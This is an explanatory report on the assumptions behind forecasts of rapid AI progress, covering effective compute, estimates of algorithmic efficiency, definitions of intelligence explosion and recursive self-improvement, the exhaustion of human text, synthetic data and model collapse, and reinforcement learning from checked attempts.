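# Synthetic data and automated AI research as assumptions in forecasts of rapid AI progress

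## How a forecast of AI progress is built, and where the assumptions enter

A forecast of AI progress estimates when AI systems will reach a given level of capability, such as doing the work of a software engineer or a research scientist, and how quickly they will improve after that. Most forecasts start from trends. The computing power used to train leading models has grown by a fairly steady factor each year, and so has the efficiency with which developers use it. Forecasts of rapid progress add a step in which AI systems take over AI research. These forecasts assume that generated data can replace scarce human data, that AI systems can do AI research, and that each improvement speeds up the next.

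### The inputs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, names compute, algorithms and data as three inputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold each year. Five more years at that pace would multiply training compute by roughly 3,000.

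Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. If last year's methods needed 100 units of compute to reach some level and this year's need 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. Data means everything a model learns from, including web text, code, worked solutions and practice tasks.

Research labour, the work of finding better methods, underlies these. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025. Researchers also need chips to run experiments. The paper cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments.

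### Effective compute

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, defines effective compute as training compute times the gain in efficiency. For example, if training compute grows 5x in a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x. The new model is then about as good as one that last year's methods would have produced with 15 times last year's compute. At those rates, effective compute grows 3,375x over three years. If efficiency grows 10x a year instead, with the same growth in training compute, effective compute grows 50x a year and 125,000x over three years.

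Capability grows more slowly than these numbers, because it rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use implies a gain of about 7 points for each tripling of compute, whether the model is small or large. Exponential growth in the inputs can therefore look like a straight line in capability, which a forecaster can extend.

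### How fast efficiency grows

Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they infer it from the improvement that compute growth doesn't explain, and their estimates vary. The standard figure, about 3x a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares it with a different kind of measurement, how fast the price of running openly available models falls at a fixed score on a science test. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, that rate is 3.2x. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

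Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the work behind the ECI, has a central estimate of 6x a year, and Ho's best guess is 10x when he includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest estimate, and Gundlach's, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is near the lowest. The last column of the table shows how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take at each rate if training compute kept growing 5x a year.

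| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency growth per year | Stated range | Years to 1,000x effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6x | – | 3.3 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x | 2.6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly initial training | 6x | 2x–50x | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | 10x | 2x–50x | 1.8 |
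| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | – | 1.6–1.2 |

Much of the variation between estimates arises because people measure different things. Gundlach holds data fixed, which excludes any gain from better data, and that may be most of the gain. Distillation, the training of a small model on a larger one's outputs, shows how large the gain from data can be. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But estimates usually don't count the teacher's compute as part of the student's, and distillation does not by itself produce a model better than the teacher. It therefore inflates estimates of catch-up far more than it advances the frontier.

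The data are also sparse. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by an implausible 5x a month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

A deeper problem is that the two factors may not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), as described by Ho, compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3x at 10^15 operations and 26x at thirty times that scale. If this pattern holds, a laboratory would record rising efficiency just by training bigger models, without inventing anything. The experiments were small, and applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude,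 so they raise a serious doubt but do not yet establish a correction.

It is reasonable to assume that efficiency improves 3x to 10x a year, though both ends of that range are uncertain. In a plain trend forecast, the choice of rate moves the thousandfold mark by less than a year. The choice matters more once AI systems do the research, because efficiency is what they would be improving.

### What a straight line takes for granted

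A forecaster can extend a trend without judging whether AI can do research, but must assume that every input will keep growing, including two that are easy to forget.

One assumption is about data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that after 2028 the stock of text on the internet will probably not grow fast enough to sustain even today's pace of progress. The paper's 22 authors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Extending a trend line into the 2030s therefore means assuming that something else will fill the gap, most likely synthetic data, which a model or program produces, or practice on tasks that a computer can score.

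The other is research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experimental compute have each grown roughly 3x a year, about the same as their figure for efficiency. So it has taken a tripling of effort to triple efficiency. If effort stopped growing, the simplest version of the economist Charles Jones's model of innovation implies that efficiency would rise by the same absolute amount each year. Starting from a pace of 3x a year, it would reach about 4.3x its initial level after three years, compared with 27x if the trend continued. Other versions of the model predict a smaller drop, but growth slows in all of them as long as ideas get harder to find. Economists have found that ideas do get harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more researchers.

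And hiring cannot triple for long. A company with 2,000 researchers would need almost 1.5 million of them after six years.

### What a forecast of acceleration adds

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They calculate that if AI reached expert level in AI research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least several million top human researchers. Research effort would then grow with model efficiency rather than recruitment, because a more efficient model lets the same chips do more work.

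Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop. Greater efficiency makes AI more capable, and AI and people together then find further efficiency gains faster. The loop can run quickly because it depends on software. A developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas factories need time to produce new chips. In a slower loop, better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data.

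### Good's argument and the gap in it

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument relies on a repetition he leaves implicit, in which the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. Even with this step made explicit, an intelligence explosion does not "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, then 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better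 one, as Good supposed, but none ever reaches 120. A better machine may also take longer to make the next improvement, if that improvement is much harder to find.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) reproduces the passage in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. This empirical claim could be false. Cunningham and colleagues name two ways the intelligence explosion could fail, which are diminishing returns to research and a bottleneck in the loop that smarter machines cannot relieve.

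### Fizzling, steady, accelerating

To see how strong the loop is, hold everything outside it fixed, with no new hires and no new chips, and time each doubling of efficiency. If the doublings take 12 months, then 15, then 19, progress is fizzling: it continues, ever more slowly. If they take 12 months every time, growth is steady. This is a knife-edge case, since the slightest change in the strength of the loop tips it one way or the other. If they take 12 months, then 9, then a little under 7, progress is accelerating. (The returns to research effort, r, lie below, at and above 1 in these three cases once AI does all the research.)

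Self-sustaining acceleration is the last of these, progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, compute or any other outside input. This acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training it is good at until the remaining parts limit overall progress.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" strictly, to mean that capabilities become infinite in finite time. The accelerating series above does this mathematically, because if each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 48 months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen, and he shows that growth can outrun every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues use the term in a looser sense that is more useful for forecasting,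 to mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of this kind that comes from better software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

### Recursive self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" causes the most confusion. Two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explain in a note for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, why they stopped using it in a technical sense. Everyone agrees it involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

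Clark has since split the term, in a distinction Cunningham quotes, into a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds. A contributor to the forum discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* treats it as a continuum that depends on how far people are removed from the process. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, instead requires that each successor be able to make comparable further improvements with less work. Progress could speed up in calendar time and still fail that test if the speedup came only from more people and machines working at once.

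A laboratory can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. If it has no human researchers left and its models find smaller and smaller gains, it has full autonomy but is fizzling. Progress could also accelerate at a laboratory where people still choose every experiment, if AI helped enough with everything else. A forecaster therefore learns very little from a claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" unless the speaker says which kind. If the speaker doesn't, the safest reading is Ord's inclusive one, which runs from slight AI assistance to complete automation and includes gains that soon fizzle out.

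### Timeline and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. Takeoff is the period after AI can do most AI research, and a takeoff forecast is about how fast progress runs in that period. One person may expect automated research within three years but a slow takeoff, because experiments still need chips and time. Another may expect it in twenty years, followed by a few months of explosive progress. The researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of a slow takeoff, which Cunningham also reproduces, contains no date: world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The two forecasts still share an assumption about AI's effect on research, because if AI speeds up research before taking it over, that feedback also brings the date forward.

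Forecasters disagree widely, even allowing for the different questions they answered. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%.

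## Whether generated text can replace scarce human text

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and people write new text far more slowly than developers add computing power. Forecasts that extend current trends into the 2030s usually assume that models can generate the missing text, and that training on it works about as well as training on human text. Models can already generate enough text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) cites a report that OpenAI alone was generating 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year, about three times the largest training set then known. It is much less clear that a model can learn anything new from such text.

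### The stock of human text

Villalobos and colleagues started with the part of the web that search engines index, which they estimated at about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each. A token, the unit in which developers count text, is roughly four bytes, or about 0.8 of an English word. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

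Much of that text is low quality. They judged that a developer could use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. But training on the same text several times is worth 3 to 5 times as much as training on it once. For example, keeping a fifth of the text and gaining fourfold from repetition leaves about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, an article on the revised paper, estimates this effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

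Training sets had been growing 2.4x a year, and the largest known ones held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. If that trend continued, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using the whole stock of human text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

Chan and colleagues cited this estimate in September 2026 to support their warning about the years after 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much lower figure, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and says developers already train on datasets approaching that size. The two figures aren't comparable, because Epoch AI includes any text good enough to train on and counts repeated passes. But the date when text runs out depends on how strictly a forecaster defines quality.

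People could supply more text in other ways, but none looks promising. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using private messages and text from closed platforms such as Facebook would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but would gravely violate users' privacy. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

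### How much data a larger model needs

Researchers describe the value of data with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. The usual form is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is a floor that no amount of training removes. The last term is the cost of having too little data. If β were 0.3, ten times the data would halve that term. If D stops growing, the term stops shrinking, and further compute can only reduce the part of the loss that comes from the model being too small.

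In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a fixed amount of compute, training a model on about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best result. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. Substituting N = D/20 gives D = √(20C/6), the best number of training tokens for a given amount of compute.

| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens |
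|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 1 × 10^29 | 29 trillion | 580 trillion |

The larger run uses 200 times the compute and needs about 14 times the data, because the need for data grows with the square root of compute. The smaller run fits easily within Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens, but the larger one does not. If compute grows 5x a year, the need for data grows about 2.2x a year, while Villalobos and colleagues expected web text to grow by at most 10% a year.

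Because the data needed grows with the square root of compute, a tenfold difference in the stock of human text changes the date it runs out by less than three years if compute grows 5x a year. Starting from 5 × 10^26 operations, a developer would use up 100 trillion tokens after 1.1 years, 300 trillion after 2.5 years and 1,000 trillion after 4 years. Any technique that makes data go five times as far allows 25 times the compute, which is two years of growth. Synthetic data that multiplies the stock only once would therefore delay the limit by a fixed time, and removing the limit would require a source that keeps growing.

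Developers don't follow the 20-token rule closely. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects heavy use will train one on far more data than the rule recommends, which is called overtraining. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times the recommended amount for the 8-billion-parameter version and about 10 times for the 70-billion-parameter version. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, also estimates that frontier models are overtrained by up to 100 times. With compute fixed, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters 100-fold takes 10 times the data. At 5 × 10^26 operations, that would require about 410 trillion tokens, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock. Villalobos and colleagues considered a more moderate fivefold overtraining, which brings the shortage forward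 by about a year.

The rule also comes from dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The talk *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) notes that frontier models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only some of their parameters on each token. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time, 20 tokens per parameter could mean 20 trillion tokens, counting all parameters, or 1 trillion, counting only those in use. The rule is therefore a better guide to how fast the need for data grows than to how much data is needed in any particular year.

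Repeating the data is the simplest response to a shortage. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that this works well for about four passes, after which the gains shrink. They found that unlimited repetition was worth 3 to 15 times the original data, but Villalobos and colleagues cut the top of the range to 5 because the highest values would take an impractical number of passes. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this gain, so adding it again would double-count it.

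A shortage of text could also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text accounted for a 12.0x gain in efficiency and better designs for 3.7x. Most of those collections are selections from the same scrape of the web, so the gains from more careful selection are limited. But the runs were tiny, at no more than 10^19 operations, and a large model may have enough capacity to cope with worse text. Cunningham and colleagues also report an opposing view from earlier work by Ho and others, that if most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from each token, the same stock of text lasts longer every year.

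### Three ways to make text

**Rewriting** uses a model to rephrase a human document or turn it into another form, such as a set of questions and answers. If the rewrite is faithful, it adds no facts. It can still help, because a model doesn't learn everything in a document from training on it once, and training on a reworded version teaches it more than repeating the original. Rewriting can also recover text from the large part of collected web pages that developers' usual filters discard, as in *RePro* (2025).

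Distillation can teach a student model facts and skills that its own data never contained. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger teacher, unless it can get better text from its own model by letting that model work longer on each answer.

In **generation with filtering**, a model produces many candidates and the developer keeps only those that pass a check. The new information comes from the check. If one candidate in 16 passes and the check is reliable, each one kept carries about four bits (the logarithm of 16 to base 2) beyond what the generator already contained. If the check is no better than chance, it adds nothing. Programs can check mathematics and code, which lets a model learn from its own attempts without any human text. Most writing has no such test, and although a second model can grade it, the grader's errors pass into the data.

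These categories overlap in practice. A model asked to rewrite a page may add information from its training, which is a form of distillation.

### Controlled experiments

Microsoft's Phi models were an early large-scale use of synthetic text. Their developers had other models write textbook-like material, on the theory that clear explanations teach more per token than ordinary web pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) summarises the case made in the Phi-4 report of December 2024 that such text particularly improves reasoning in long training runs, where more web text brings little. The Phi-4 developers also acknowledged that synthetic text, which can't supply facts the generating model lacks, may leave a model less well grounded in facts and more prone to invent them.

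Kang and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models to compare natural and synthetic training text under the same conditions. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web. A 7-billion-parameter model generated three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clean prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters. Each kind made up all, two thirds or one third of a training set, and web text made up the rest.

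Mixtures of generated text and web text did best. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds textbooks stayed behind it. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't produce better training text, which suggests that the gain from rewriting doesn't depend much on a strong generator.

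The speed-up is impressive, but the experiment provides limited evidence about a shortage of human text. The web text was unfiltered, so part of the benefit of rewriting may have come from cleaning, which an ordinary filter could have done. The researchers also had plenty of human text, so they measured how fast a model learns, not how well it performs when text runs out. Their results became less favourable to synthetic data as models grew, though not as training sets grew.

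In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) tested a text shortage by giving models of 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text recommended under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model had 4 billion tokens instead of 40 billion. They chose a tenth because the next step at the frontier, with 100 times the compute, would need 10 times the data.

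The SynPro method trains a model on the available text and rewritten versions of it until the model stops improving. It then retrains the rewriting model, rewarding it for good prose, faithfulness to the source, and text that resembles what the main model has yet to learn. The improved rewriter produces a new batch of text, which is added to the existing data, and the main model resumes training. Repeating the cycle stopped improving the main model after three rounds.

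Yu and Xiong measured the result in effective tokens, the amount of fresh human text that would give the same score in a single pass. SynPro gave 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as simple repetition. At the two larger sizes, it also beat training on the full amount of fresh text, though Yu and Xiong caution that the two results aren't directly comparable.

This is the best direct evidence for the premise. If the multiplier held at the frontier, it would be worth one and a half to two years of growth in compute on top of what repetition provides. That is far from certain, since a frontier model may be a thousand times larger than the largest one tested. The scores came from nine tests of everyday reasoning, language and general knowledge, and text in question-and-answer form may simply be good practice for such tests. The rewriter was also built from an existing chat model trained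 on much more text than the experiment allowed. The reward for faithfulness should keep most of that outside knowledge out of the rewritten text, but probably not all of it.

Some evidence suggests that rewriting works in larger runs. According to a forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a training run on 15.5 trillion tokens included rewritten text, which did better there than plain repetition for knowledge and mathematics.

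### Model collapse

The best-known argument against replacing human text with generated text is that models trained on model output degenerate. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on data generated by the one before. Rare kinds of content disappeared first, and with more rounds the output became more uniform and less like real text.

Sampling alone can cause this. If one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a perfect model of those documents generates 1,000 new ones, there is a 37% chance that none of the new ones mentions the disease. A model trained only on the new documents would then have no information about the disease, and no later model in the series could recover it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of error that build up alongside this one. A model may be unable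 to represent the true pattern, or training may fail to find the best version of the model.

Shumailov and colleagues had circulated a first version of the paper in 2023, and in April 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the result depends on throwing the real data away. In their experiments, errors kept growing when each round's generated data replaced the old data, but levelled off when it was added to the old data. Shumailov and colleagues had also found less damage when they kept some of the original data.

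A simple model explains the difference. Suppose each model estimates a single average from its data and generates a new batch of data around that estimate. Let the first model's expected squared error be 1. If every batch replaces the last, each round adds another 1, and the error after ten rounds is 10. If all the batches stay in the pool, the tenth is a tenth of the data, so its random error moves the estimate a tenth as far and adds 1/100 to the expected squared error. The total after ten rounds is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/100, or about 1.55, and it stays below 1.65 however many rounds follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for linear regression.

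But ten batches of real data would have reduced the error to 0.1. Keeping the old data prevents collapse in this example, but the generated batches contribute nothing, and the final model is slightly worse than the first. Forecasts of rapid progress depend on generated text improving a model as fresh human text would, not just on avoiding collapse. That improvement requires information from somewhere else, such as a checker, a better teacher or parts of the source that the model hasn't yet learned.

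Later theory has added conditions to the reply. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reviews studies which find that avoiding collapse depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how fast the dataset grows, and that even accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an open dispute in which some researchers have confirmed that errors level off, while others argue that accumulation only delays collapse, or that mixing in real data doesn't prevent it.

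Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the share of real data. In the simple model above, that share shrinks every round. *ForTIFAI* (2025) similarly reduces real text from the entire training set to about 15% over six stages. A developer can choose a much higher share and filter the generated text it adds.

The large experiments are more reassuring about rewriting human text than about generating new text from scratch. In a single round of training on synthetic text, Kang and colleagues found that rewritten text caused no degradation, while mixtures with generated textbooks showed the pattern that collapse theory predicts. Yu and Xiong found that their rewritten text kept the variety of the original. This fits the theory, because each rewritten page is based on a human one. For the same reason, the supply of safe synthetic text depends on the supply of human text.

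### What two forecasts of 2024 assumed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was plausible. He accepted that laboratories were running short of internet text and that this could stall progress, but he expected them to find a solution. His case for this rested mostly on analogy and included no measurement of what synthetic data could add. He compared a model in training, which skims a textbook, with a student who reads it slowly, thinks about it and works through problems, and argued that a training method closer to the student's should get much more out of the same book. He also cited AlphaGo, the Go program that learned first from human games and then from playing against itself, and industry insiders' confidence.

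Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from the same year, was more cautious. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, but it left synthetic data out of that estimate and supplemented text with images and video instead. Epoch AI guessed that the internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At about 22 tokens per image or second of video, these add some 400 trillion tokens. With allowances for quality and repetition, the total came to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. By the 20-token rule, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 820 trillion tokens, so the low end of that range would not be enough. Epoch AI called data the most uncertain of the limits it studied. It is also unclear whether video can replace text in teaching a model to reason.

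Epoch AI's case for synthetic data is more specific than Aschenbrenner's. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a developer can use compute to generate many attempts and keep the good ones. A model can also write better text by reasoning step by step. Epoch AI estimated that using 10 times as much compute to reason through an answer improves it as much as training the model with 10 times the compute. A current model could therefore write suitable training text for its successor.

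A model trained with 10 times the compute of its predecessor has about 3.2 times the parameters. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes 6. If the predecessor generates 10 tokens for each token of finished text, it uses 2 × 10 / 3.2, or about 6.3, operations per finished token for each parameter of the successor. Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on it, which doubles the total. With compute growing 5x a year, this causes a delay of only about five months.

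The shortage would hardly matter to a forecast if that calculation held for text in general. That would require the improvement from reasoning to carry over to every kind of text and to last from one generation to the next. Epoch AI itself called the idea very speculative, and nobody had yet shown it working in the initial training of a frontier model. Epoch AI also warned that with imperfect checks, quality could stop improving however much compute a developer used.

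Since then, the shortage hasn't visibly slowed the field. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in December 2024 that the industry had reached "peak data". Eleven months later Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, said that the latest improvement was as large as any before it and that there were "no walls in sight", though he was describing his own company's product. Generating synthetic data has become a regular item in developers' research budgets, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

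Both forecasts have been right so far that data would not stop progress by now. This is only weak evidence that generated text can replace human text, because human text may not have run short yet. By the 20-token rule, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations uses about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimated stock, and the median date for exhausting that stock was 2028. Much of the recent progress also came from a different source. Chan and colleagues credit synthetic data in mathematics and coding, where models make attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Both forecasts had pointed to this kind of learning, but it works best where results can be checked easily and reliably. *From AGI to ASI* still described it as unclear in June 2026 how far generated data could supply the general text from which the next frontier models first learn about the world.

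## Whether models can learn from their own checked attempts

A model can make its own training data if an external check can identify which of its attempts succeeded. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer, such as a proof checker or a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right one. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the method to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. Forecasts of rapid progress assume that the method can take models past anything people have demonstrated, and that the gains extend to work that no program can easily check.

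### From attempts to training data

A well-documented case is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described in *Nature* that September in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In DeepSeek's method, the model receives a question and writes a group of answers, each with its reasoning. A program then runs the code or compares the final number with the known answer. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. The next step compares each score with the rest of the group:

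advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If only one of 64 is correct, its advantage is +7.9, so training reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly. If all 64 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

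The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. To keep training stable, the formula limits how much one round can change the model and penalises differences from a reference copy. Guo and colleagues periodically replaced that copy with the latest version, which let the model change a lot over thousands of steps.

To train a model on its own checked attempts, people have to supply questions and a way to check the answers, but they don't have to write out solutions for the model to imitate. Checking an answer can take much less effort than finding it. A person looking for the two prime factors of 1,022,117 by trial division might have to try 169 primes, while checking the answer 1,009 × 1,013 takes one multiplication.

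As with filtered text, the new information comes from the check, and each pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit. An attempt gives one bit if the model solves the problem half the time, 0.14 bits if it solves it 2% of the time, and none if it never solves it. A model therefore learns far less from each attempt than from reading a good worked solution, but it can also learn from problems that have no such solution.

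Developers choose training tasks that a model solves only some of the time. For a 2026 Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build training tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

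### From Go to mathematics

The hope that such training can help a model surpass its teachers comes in large part from results in Go. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing only against itself, starting from random moves. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Because it trained on no human games, human skill did not limit what it could learn.

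Go suits this method unusually well. The rules determine the winner of every game without error, and because the program plays a copy of itself, its opponent improves as fast as it does. Even random moves produce a winner, so there is always a success to learn from. But random text almost never solves a mathematics problem, so a language model must start with enough ability to succeed occasionally, which it gets from human text.

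DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text, using 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked answers. By the company's own measurements, the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, rose from 15.6% (about 5 problems) to 77.9% (about 23). R1, which also had a stage of training under human supervision, scored 79.8%, according to Nature Asia.

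Guo and colleagues argue that imitation can hold a model back, because people's written solutions often leave out the second thoughts and checks that led to them. R1-Zero learned to reconsider and check its work without being shown examples during reinforcement learning. But Guo and colleagues report in their supplement that the base model's training text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. They say this exposure helped the base model produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could pick out and improve. So the result doesn't settle whether R1-Zero learned to solve new problems or only became better at using what it had already absorbed.

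### Whether training adds new abilities

If reinforcement learning can only select among answers that a base model already produces, its gains will stop once the model reliably gives its best answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Most of the mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

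The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

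Training can raise a model's usual score while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

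*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that a base model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. When that study also required correct reasoning, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the answers to some of the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. That sample is tiny, but they also tested code, where guessing a program that passes every unit test is nearly impossible. Lucky guesses probably explain some but not all of the base models' advantage in mathematics.

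*The Invisible Leash* (2025) also found that current training mostly preserves the range of a base model's solutions without extending it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points to a cause in the training formula, which gets no signal from problems at the edge of a model's ability because no attempt at them succeeds.

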